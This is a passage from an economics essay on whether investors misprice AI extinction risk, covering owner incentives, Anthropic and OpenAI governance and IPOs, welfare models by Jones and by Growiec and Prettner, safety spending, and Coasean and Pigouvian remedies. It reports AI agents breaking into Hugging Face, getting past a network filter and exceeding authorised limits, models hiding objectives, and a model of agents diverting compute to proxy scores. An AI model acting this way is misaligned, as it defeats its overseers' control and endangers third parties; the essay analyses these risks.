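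Hanson later told MIRI that he would instead assume a whole AI industry, in which each firm makes a small part of the product, competes with several others to make it, and improves it only slightly with each innovation. Hanson's review *Miller's Singularity Rising* (2012) quotes Miller explaining this scepticism with the villains in James Bond films, who invent unmatched weapons on private islands. Real weapons take so much time and money to develop that a few henchmen could not out-invent the rest of the world. An AI slightly cleverer than the best human scientist would likewise be competing against all of humanity's research.

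Miller thought there was a significant chance of an intelligence explosion. He conceded that nothing in the history of technology resembles one, and that his analysis is worthless to anyone who considers one sufficiently unlikely.

Hanson's picture of the industry also weakens his point about owners. If each firm contributes only a small part, its owner can do little to prevent a catastrophe, and may ignore it for the same reason a small investor does. Gradual progress would instead help by giving customers, rivals and governments time to notice a problem and react.

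Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book edited by Eden and colleagues in 2013, doubted that investors could identify the dangerous firms. A company might hide its AGI project or lie about it. Even an accurate report would sound much like reports from projects that had failed, and very few small investors could tell an AGI about to explode in capability from one that would merely make some people rich. If McCluskey is right, investors won't favour dangerous firms as Miller feared, but they won't punish them either, so share prices can do little to restrain those firms.

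### What a controlling owner would risk

A controlling owner can change what the firm does, so p′(x) is not zero. But a selfish owner counts only the effect on themselves (m = 1), so the wedge, p′(x)·v·(N − 1), is the effect on everyone else on Earth.

In an example with invented numbers, a founder owns 2% of a laboratory and can approve a project that would add $50 billion to its value. The founder would gain $1 billion, but the project might also cause human extinction. The founder values their own life at $20 billion, and every other life is worth $10 million, as in the earlier example.

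| Who decides | Highest chance of extinction they would accept |
|---|---|
| A selfish founder | About 1 in 20 |
| A founder who values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of their own | About 1 in 76,000 |
| A planner who counts everyone equally | About 1 in 1.6 million |

Fear of death stops the selfish founder from taking a one-in-ten chance of extinction, but not a one-in-a-hundred chance, which would have an expected cost to other people of $800 trillion. So Hanson is right that a controlling owner would consider these outcomes, but the owner could still give them far less than their full social weight.

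A little concern for other people restrains a founder much more than the fear of death does. The founder in the second row is not especially generous, yet will accept only about 1/4,000 of the risk that the selfish founder would. The same concern would change almost nothing in a small investor, who can't stop the project. Concern for others seems to deserve more weight than the fear of death in any argument that owners restrain their firms.

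It helps only if the owner judges the risk correctly, though. If ten founders could each start such a project, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger is the most likely to go ahead. An altruistic owner may also speed up, as in Tan's model of the race, because they trust themselves more than their rivals. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that and still runs an AI company presumably thinks the company adds little to the danger or reduces it.

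### Owners with a share of everything

Universal owners have a financial reason to care about harm to other companies. These are investors, such as large pension funds, that hold shares in so much of the economy that damage by one company reduces the profits of others in their portfolios. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and a laboratory could earn another $100 million by skipping security work that would prevent $300 million of losses at other listed companies. If the laboratory skipped the work, the fund would gain $5 million from the laboratory and lose $15 million elsewhere, so it would want the work done, while an investor who owned only the laboratory's shares would not. A universal owner also gains nothing when one of its laboratories takes business from another.

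But the fund bears only the harm that reduces profits. If an engineered virus killed a million people, the fund would lose their spending and labour, but it would not bear the loss of the value of their lives. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, the fund would gain. And after an extinction, a diversified portfolio would be worth as little as a concentrated one, so the tie between the stock and the bond remains.

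The laboratories already share some owners. At Anthropic's IPO price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google also makes the rival Gemini models, so a loss on its stake would offset part of what it gained by beating Anthropic. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that both companies receive non-voting shares, which limits how directly they could slow Anthropic down.

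### Selling shares or voting them

Milton Friedman argued that a company should make as much money as it legally can and leave its shareholders to spend their own money on good causes. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Often they can't, and shareholders who care about the harm would be better off if the company made less money and did less damage. Extinction is the extreme case, because shareholders couldn't reverse it with any amount of money.

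Shareholders who object to a project can sell their shares or vote against it. Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). When concerned investors sell, the price falls a little and less concerned investors buy. In their model, voting leads to the best decision for society if most shareholders are diversified and even slightly socially responsible, whereas selling generally doesn't.

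Being small makes Miller's investors ignore the catastrophe when they buy shares, but it could make them more careful when they vote. The dystopian project from the earlier example would earn $100 million and do $80 billion of expected harm. A sole owner would have to give up $100 million to stop it, and would do so only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about an 800th of their own. Somebody with a millionth of the shares would give up only $100. If that person's vote decided the matter, they would vote against the project as long as they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about an 800-millionth of their own.

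For this to work, shareholders have to get a vote on the project, understand the danger, and vote as though the result depended on them. Hart and Zingales also worry about takeovers. A small shareholder's decision rarely determines whether a bid succeeds, so even shareholders with moral concerns may sell to a buyer who doesn't share them.

Most evidence suggests that selling shares has little effect on a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. Other investors need only a slightly higher return to buy the shares. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the share prices of companies that did business there. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that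 divestment had changed the cost of capital too little to affect companies' investment decisions.

*The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, is the best-known evidence on the other side. It found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares earned higher returns than comparable shares, as would be expected if many institutions refuse to own them. But the higher returns may have other causes, such as the companies' exposure to lawsuits.

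Even if divestment raised the return that investors require, it might not stop an AI project. If the required return rose from 10% to 11%, a company would drop projects expected to return 10.5% but keep one expected to return 30%. Investors can still limit a company that depends on new money. OpenAI reduced the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investor interest fell short, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Nothing in that report suggests that investors held back because of safety concerns.

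### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027.

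According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty raises m above 1, but the law doesn't specify by how much. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people outside the deal must rely on them to do so.

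The public has very little say in Anthropic's decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's special share nor the founders' carries any right to profits. UA.News reports in *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* that this arrangement makes an unwanted takeover harder. That would prevent the kind of sale that worries Hart and Zingales, but the arrangement also prevents the vote they favour.

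Each founder has about $20 billion at stake at the offer price, based on the 241 million to 245 million ordinary shares that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for each of them. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and that the arrangement starts to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days.

Zvi expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as it matters, and points out that they can overrule the trust if employees support them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its independence would matter most if the founders wanted to take a risk that the trustees didn't, but the founders might then be able to overrule them.

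### What Anthropic told its investors

Miller predicted that no payoff would attract investors to a firm that would choose a utopia over their profits. Anthropic came close to warning investors that it might be such a firm when it told them its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, as NDTV Profit reports in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the company's legal form.

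If they did, the discount was too small to cause Anthropic difficulty. In November, it sold about 980 million shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Trading opened the next day at $111.50. Investors may have expected Anthropic to earn so much that they could tolerate some sacrifice, or they may have thought a utopia that cancelled their shares was too unlikely to matter. Under the second explanation, Miller's reasoning would still be valid, but one of its conditions would not be met.

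Anthropic also told them that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, it warned more specifically that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect it. It also warned that the models have become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure, and that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

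The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such warnings are weak evidence of restraint, because companies have to disclose risks and a clear warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. A specialist in share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. Zvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

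Share prices could still restrain a company from causing smaller disasters. If a break-in drove customers away, the company would lose profits in a world where money still mattered. However, its rivals would bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading laboratory could bring a public backlash and regulation for the whole industry. Share prices do not restrain a company from causing extinction, and Zvi also assumes that neither Anthropic's shares nor its bonds would do better than the other in that case.

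### Can wages discipline AI agents?

Prices might also influence the AI systems themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity over to AI agents. An agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. An agent that diverts some capacity to the proxy keeps going until

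f · π = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here π is the profit from one more unit of useful computing, and f is the share of profits the firm expects to survive any common disaster. The agent diverts an amount b of computing, ψ is the weight it puts on the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly its benefit from diverting more declines.

If agents everywhere divert more computing, firms have less useful AI per worker and want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which raises π and gives the agents a reason to do more real work. Misaligned agents may divert nothing if they put little enough weight on the proxy.

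Common risk weakens this discipline. More diversion raises the chance of a disaster that strikes every firm, and such a disaster destroys profits without affecting proxy scores. As f falls, useful work becomes less attractive and agents divert even more. If each unit of diversion leads to Γ further units, the total is 1/(1 − Γ) times the original amount, so a Γ of 0.5 doubles it.

If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states depending on what agents expect. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99% of output. If agents expect little diversion, they divert about 3% of capacity, which implies a 14% chance of disaster. If they expect a lot of diversion, they divert about 87%, and disaster is almost certain. Only the bad outcome would remain if the proxy score had 20% more weight, while agents would divert nothing if it had 30% less.

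Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. An owner allows for the chance of a common disaster but takes that chance as given, much as Miller's small investor does. Three effects can make the owner install too much:

- **Price effect:** when all firms expand, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable relative to the proxy.
- **Incentive effect:** greater common risk encourages agents to divert more.
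- **Direct risk effect:** the extra diversion makes the disaster more likely.

Under the model's conditions, all three effects reduce welfare. If owners hire workers before the agents allocate the computing, the price effect disappears, but the other two can still cause too much investment.

An economy with two sectors can instead have too little AI. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and consumers need both. Adding AI capacity to the device sector produces more devices but also more diversion in that sector. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so software agents switch from diversion to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, diversion falls by more in software than it rises in devices, and people would gain from more investment. The result disappears if one product can easily replace the other.

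A charge on AI capacity can therefore backfire. In the same example, a small charge on one sector raises welfare, but a charge on the other lowers it. Paying to verify agents' work isn't always enough either, because if every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can work better, because it reduces diversion and risk without cutting useful production.

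Pinter used leading AI models to generate plausible parameter values. The central estimates imply a single outcome, with little diversion and little amplification from common risk, though the adverse scenarios allow much greater losses. These estimates don't measure how AI agents behave, and AI models may be unreliable at assessing how far AI can be trusted. The discipline also depends on firms needing human workers, so an AGI that could replace those workers would presumably weaken it, possibly just when the danger was greatest.

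### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

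On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

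These pauses are evidence that laboratories sometimes give up speed for safety without waiting for their rivals. But ordinary business reasons could explain most of them. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks being sued. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. Regulators were paying attention too. Axios reported that a US senator had opened an investigation of OpenAI by mid-September, and that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the industry since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

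Restraint for those reasons still supports the view that companies respond to costs they bear themselves. It does not show that owners would hold back from a project whose main danger was extinction, which would leave no customers or courts to impose such costs. The training pauses are somewhat better evidence of such restraint than the shelved release, because the models were not yet on sale. But the pauses followed incidents that had already alarmed people outside the company. A long pause that was not prompted by an incident would be much more persuasive.

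The pauses were also short, at least in August. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and to resist business and political pressure. But Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, and that its plan depends on AI that improves AI.

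Anthropic could afford to pause for some months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. A pause of a year or two would be far more expensive, because its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

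## How large the gap is, and which way it points

Miller compares research that could only end well with research that could only end badly. An investor in a real laboratory is probably buying some chance of each. Whether society would benefit from the investor putting in more or less money then depends on the odds of each outcome, and on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good a utopia would be.

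### When a project could end either way

Suppose that an intelligence explosion, if one occurs, has a probability q of being good. A good one is worth G to the average person and a bad one costs the average person B. The expected value, qG − (1 − q)B, takes the place of v in the wedge, so the external effect of another dollar is positive only if

q > B / (G + B)

If a disaster would be as bad as a utopia would be good, the threshold for the chance of a good outcome is 50%. If the disaster would be nine times as bad (B = 9G), the threshold is 90%, so investors overfund even a project with an 80% chance of ending well.

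The odds also determine the size of the wedge. In this invented example, G is $1 million, B is $9 million, and $1 billion again raises the chance of an explosion by one in a million:

| Chance that an explosion would be good | External effect of each dollar |
|---|---|
| 100% | +$8 |
| 95% | +$4 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 80% | −$8 |
| 50% | −$32 |
| 0% | −$72 |

The gap is small when q is near the threshold, even though the stakes are enormous. But somebody who lowers their estimate of q from 95% to 80% must conclude that a project is overfunded by twice as much as they previously thought it was underfunded.

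Money can also change the odds. If p is the chance of an explosion and another dollar raises q by q′, the dollar has an additional external value of p·q′·(G + B) per person, which is positive whatever q is. If the chance of an explosion is 10%, $1 billion of safety research that raised q by one in a million would be worth $1 to each person, or $8 billion in total. So someone who thinks AI in general gets too much money can consistently think safety research gets too little. The exception is safety research that also makes an explosion more likely, for instance by making AI easier to sell, because raising the chance of an explosion does harm when q is below the threshold.

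q can't be inferred from published guesses at the chance of "doom". In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) divide the path to extinction into stages. First, someone builds transformative AI, which can do all valuable work better than people. Next, it takes over the important decisions. Then either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or they begin well but nobody can correct them when they go wrong. If each of these four events has a 50% chance, the chance of doom is 19% and the chance that a takeover ends well is 25%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the chance of doom is 15% and the chance that a takeover ends well is 81%. Two people can therefore nearly agree about doom but disagree widely about q. In both cases, q is below 90%.

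### Why flattening utility raises the threshold

Economists model utility as a curve that flattens as consumption grows, and γ in the interest-rate formula sets how quickly it flattens. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, no matter how large consumption becomes.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Set the utility of being dead at 0 and that of an average American year at 6. If γ is 2, utility is then

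u = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. A good explosion that made people infinitely rich would therefore gain them 1, while extinction would cost them 6, which puts the threshold at 6/7, or 86%. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the threshold is 92%. The flatter curve shrinks G and leaves B alone.

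These figures assume that without AI people would stay as rich as they are now. If consumption would have grown by 2% a year anyway, people have less to gain from AI and more to lose. With a γ of 2, the threshold in Jones's full model is about 93%.

Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates of γ are above 1. But those estimates are based on how individuals treat their own money, and the two economists concede that they may not apply to how humanity should treat a risk to its existence.

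### Growth against extinction

In a 2024 journal article, Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to another year of growth. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk).

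If γ is 1, people stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth 5 times annual consumption. It is already worth 6 times, so they should never start. Jones calls the two annual risks "completely made up", and the sharp difference between their results is a good reason not to take any single answer from this model very seriously.

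His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. The highest risk worth accepting is 1 minus the threshold for q. In this table, "longer lives" means AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
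| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk very little, but longer lives multiply it several times. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because extinction and ordinary death both take them away.

Whether investors overfund or underfund AI may therefore depend more on how much it lengthens lives than on how rich it makes people. If γ were 2, and Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity were the chance given an intelligence explosion, investors would be overfunding an AI that made people infinitely rich. They would be underfunding one that also doubled people's lifespans.

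Jones points out that his model leaves out two considerations that favour caution. First, many people think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas his planner treats them as equally bad. Second, it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, although waiting would also lead to deaths.

### A stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner's planner rejects transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. The planner compares a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year. With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising as people consume more, the planner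 never accepts transformative AI.

The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2. The second figure is thousands of times stricter than Jones's for the same γ.

Most of that difference comes from the value of life assumed in each model. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. That is $17 million at the $40,000 a year that Jones uses, compared with his $250,000. If a year of life were worth six times a year's consumption, as Jones assumes, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a risk of about 16%. So the 0.28% limit is weak evidence that investors overfund AI, unless one thinks governments undervalue life by a factor of about 70.

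Their finding that safety is worth a great deal holds up better. With a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%.

Growiec and Prettner add that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even if the chance of doom were below 0.01%, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates. This seems to be a mistake, because their calculation starts after AI has taken over and assumes a 1% chance of each kind of failure. Their own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at only 0.5%.

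They also measure what complete safety would be worth, but a planner deciding how much to spend needs to know how much safety the money would buy.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones takes up that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, and asks what share of GDP people should spend each year to make it safer. His main assumptions are:

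- Without any spending, there is a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

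| Change | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only if

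ξ · T · W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is what removing all of that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. With Jones's main assumptions, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety research were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be nothing.

Nobody has measured ξ, which seems to be the weakest part of the estimate. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact right number. To check whether such large sums are absurd, Jones compares them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3% and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

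Actual spending is far below every positive figure in the table. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so 1% is about $290 billion. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main donors, add up to roughly $540 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one donor gives through another.

The list also leaves out governments and the laboratories' own research. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and its American equivalent $10 million. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Even if governments and laboratories together spent ten times as much as the donors, the total would be about $20 billion,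 less than a tenth of Jones's 1%.

Spending has grown quickly from about $9 million in 2017, a figure *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* takes from an early survey. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal", based partly on figures from 2020 and 2022. Donors now give many times more, but the underinvestment is still colossal if Jones is even roughly right.

A laboratory could also reduce the risk by moving computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), doing this mostly early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. In both cases, also taking computing power from research on new capabilities would lower the risk by less than one percentage point more. Like Jones's results, these depend on how productive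 safety research turns out to be.

Jones calls his main calculation selfish, but only because it ignores future generations. It still assumes that everybody pays and everybody benefits, which an investor acting alone can't assume. He concludes that the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and that some other arrangement could almost certainly make people better off without making anyone worse off. He has since joined the industry, and Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists him among three economists who left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind.

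### Whose welfare counts

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. An argument that counts everyone who might ever live implies that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democracy can't base its policy on that. Other defenders of counting only the living argue that nobody is harmed by never being born.

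People alive today don't all have the same interests. In Jones's first model, with a γ of 2 and an annual risk of 2%, the average American should refuse the AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they should accept the AI for a while. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few politicians and executives who will decide are much less afraid of the risk than most people.

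Philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord give great weight to future people, because they think a life matters just as much if it starts later. Counting future people makes safety research more valuable, as the 29.5% in the table shows, but it can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. When Jones cuts his planner's effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, keeping γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It would fall to zero if the planner didn't discount at all. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

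That last figure is so high partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that. A planner who cared only about average welfare at each moment would see no gain in having more people alive.

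Even investors who care about everyone can disagree with society if they use a different discount rate. Suppose that B is nine times G, and that a good explosion pays off immediately while a bad one does its harm 50 years later, perhaps because an AI that began with good goals couldn't be corrected. A planner who discounts at 2% a year values the later harm at 3.3 times G, which puts the threshold at 77%. An investor who discounts at 10% values it at less than a tenth of G, which puts the threshold at 7%. If a project had an even chance of ending well, the investor would consider it good for humanity and the planner would consider it very bad.

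Those who favour a low social rate argue that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. Those who favour the market rate reply that this rate reflects the choices people actually make, and that money invested at 10% could do more for future people than money spent on protecting them at a lower return. This reply is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the returns.

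Some economists distrust multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) complains of the "Pascalian fanaticism" of those who give overwhelming weight to the far future. He also considered an intelligence explosion science fiction, though he was writing before AI did much of the work of building AI. One remedy he mentions is to ignore very small probabilities. That would work poorly for investment, because 10,000 projects that each raised the chance of disaster by one in a million would together raise it by about one percentage point, and ignoring each project's risk would mean ignoring the total. The other remedy is a utility curve with a ceiling, which makes Jones's planner cautious.

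### When nobody can tell the paths apart

These thresholds are useful only to someone who can estimate q. With a threshold of 90%, an investor would have to distinguish a 95% chance of a good explosion from an 80% chance, but expert guesses at the chance of doom range from zero to almost 100%. Miller's result ranks a utopian path above a dystopian one but doesn't identify which firm to fund, so two investors who accept his argument could still disagree about whether to fund a laboratory or shut it down.

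More evidence about AI progress doesn't necessarily show how large the gap is or which way it points. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how far this would speed up AI or create severe risks. They want governments to be able to see more of what happens inside AI laboratories.

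Research that revealed the odds could be extremely valuable. Suppose that a share h of similar-looking projects are utopian and the rest are dystopian. Without research, a planner has to fund all of them or none. Perfect research would let the planner fund only the utopian ones. This gains hG if the planner would otherwise have funded none, and avoids a loss of (1 − h)B if the planner would have funded them all. The value of the research is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is greatest when h is at the threshold, where funding all the projects is exactly as good as funding none.

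In the earlier example, a $1 billion project has an external effect of +$8 billion if it is utopian and −$72 billion if it is dystopian. The average value of testing one project is then:

| Share of projects that are utopian | Perfect test | Test that is right 99% of the time | Test that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 billion | $3.6 billion | 0 |
| 90% | $7.2 billion | $7.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
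| 99% | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | 0 |

A test that is right 90% of the time is worthless if half the projects are dystopian, because a project that passes has a 90% chance of being utopian, which only brings it to the threshold. The test is also worthless if 99% of projects are utopian, because a project that fails is still more than 90% likely to be utopian. Nobody has shown that any test can predict the outcome of an intelligence explosion with 99% accuracy, and an AI that can hide its objectives makes such a test harder to build.

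These calculations also assume that someone acts on the results. The selfish investor in the worked example knew exactly what the dystopian project might do and funded it anyway. The results are valuable only if they reach people who care about the rest of humanity and have the power to start or stop a project.

Such findings are a public good, as safety is, because once one is published, every regulator can use it and its discoverer can't charge the billions of people it protects. A selfish investor's share of the $7.2 billion in the table is 90 cents. Traders can sometimes profit from private information about a company, for example by selling its shares before an expensive accident. But they can't profit from correctly predicting an extinction, so they have little reason to pay for research into the worst outcomes.

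The laboratories are in the best position to do this research, but they may not want to share the results. A laboratory could lose customers and investors by publishing evidence that its own design is dangerous, and it would have an incentive to exaggerate any fault it found in a rival's. Some useful evidence already exists but isn't public, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

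## What taxes, liability, shared prizes and subsidies could correct

An investment in AI can endanger people outside the deal, take business from rivals and produce knowledge that others use for free. These effects are separate terms in the wedge, p′(x)·v·(N − m) − b + s, so a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Bargaining

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that the people affected by an externality can sometimes correct it themselves. In the steel example, the last 200 tons earn the owner $2,000 and cost the neighbours $4,000. If the owner has a right to make smoke, the neighbours can pay $3,000 for a promise to stop at 400 tons. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner will buy permission for only 400 tons, because permission for the last 200 would cost more than they earn. Output is the same in both cases, but who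 pays depends on who holds the right.

Such bargaining works only if it costs nothing, which Coase himself called a very unrealistic assumption. In the worked example, 1.25 cents from each of the world's eight billion people would change the investor's mind. But anyone who kept their 1.25 cents would get the same protection, as long as the others paid. If everyone instead had a right not to be put at risk, the laboratory would need eight billion signatures, and any one person could hold out for most of the profit. People who aren't born yet can't sign or pay. A fund that paid firms not to build dangerous AI would also encourage others to threaten to build it.

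Bargaining among the laboratories is more plausible because there are only a few of them, and in Gan's model a common rule removes most of the danger. But they would have to trust one another, and competition law might forbid the agreement. They would also bargain only over their own losses.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Pigou's remedy is a government tax equal to the expected external harm, which doesn't require the victims to negotiate. In the steel example, a tax of $20 a ton makes the owner stop at 400 tons. For investment, the tax on each extra dollar would be −p′(x)·v·(N − m), which becomes a subsidy when v is positive. In the worked example, the tax on the dystopian project would be almost $80 for each dollar invested, or about $80 billion in all, and nobody would pay that to earn $100 million.

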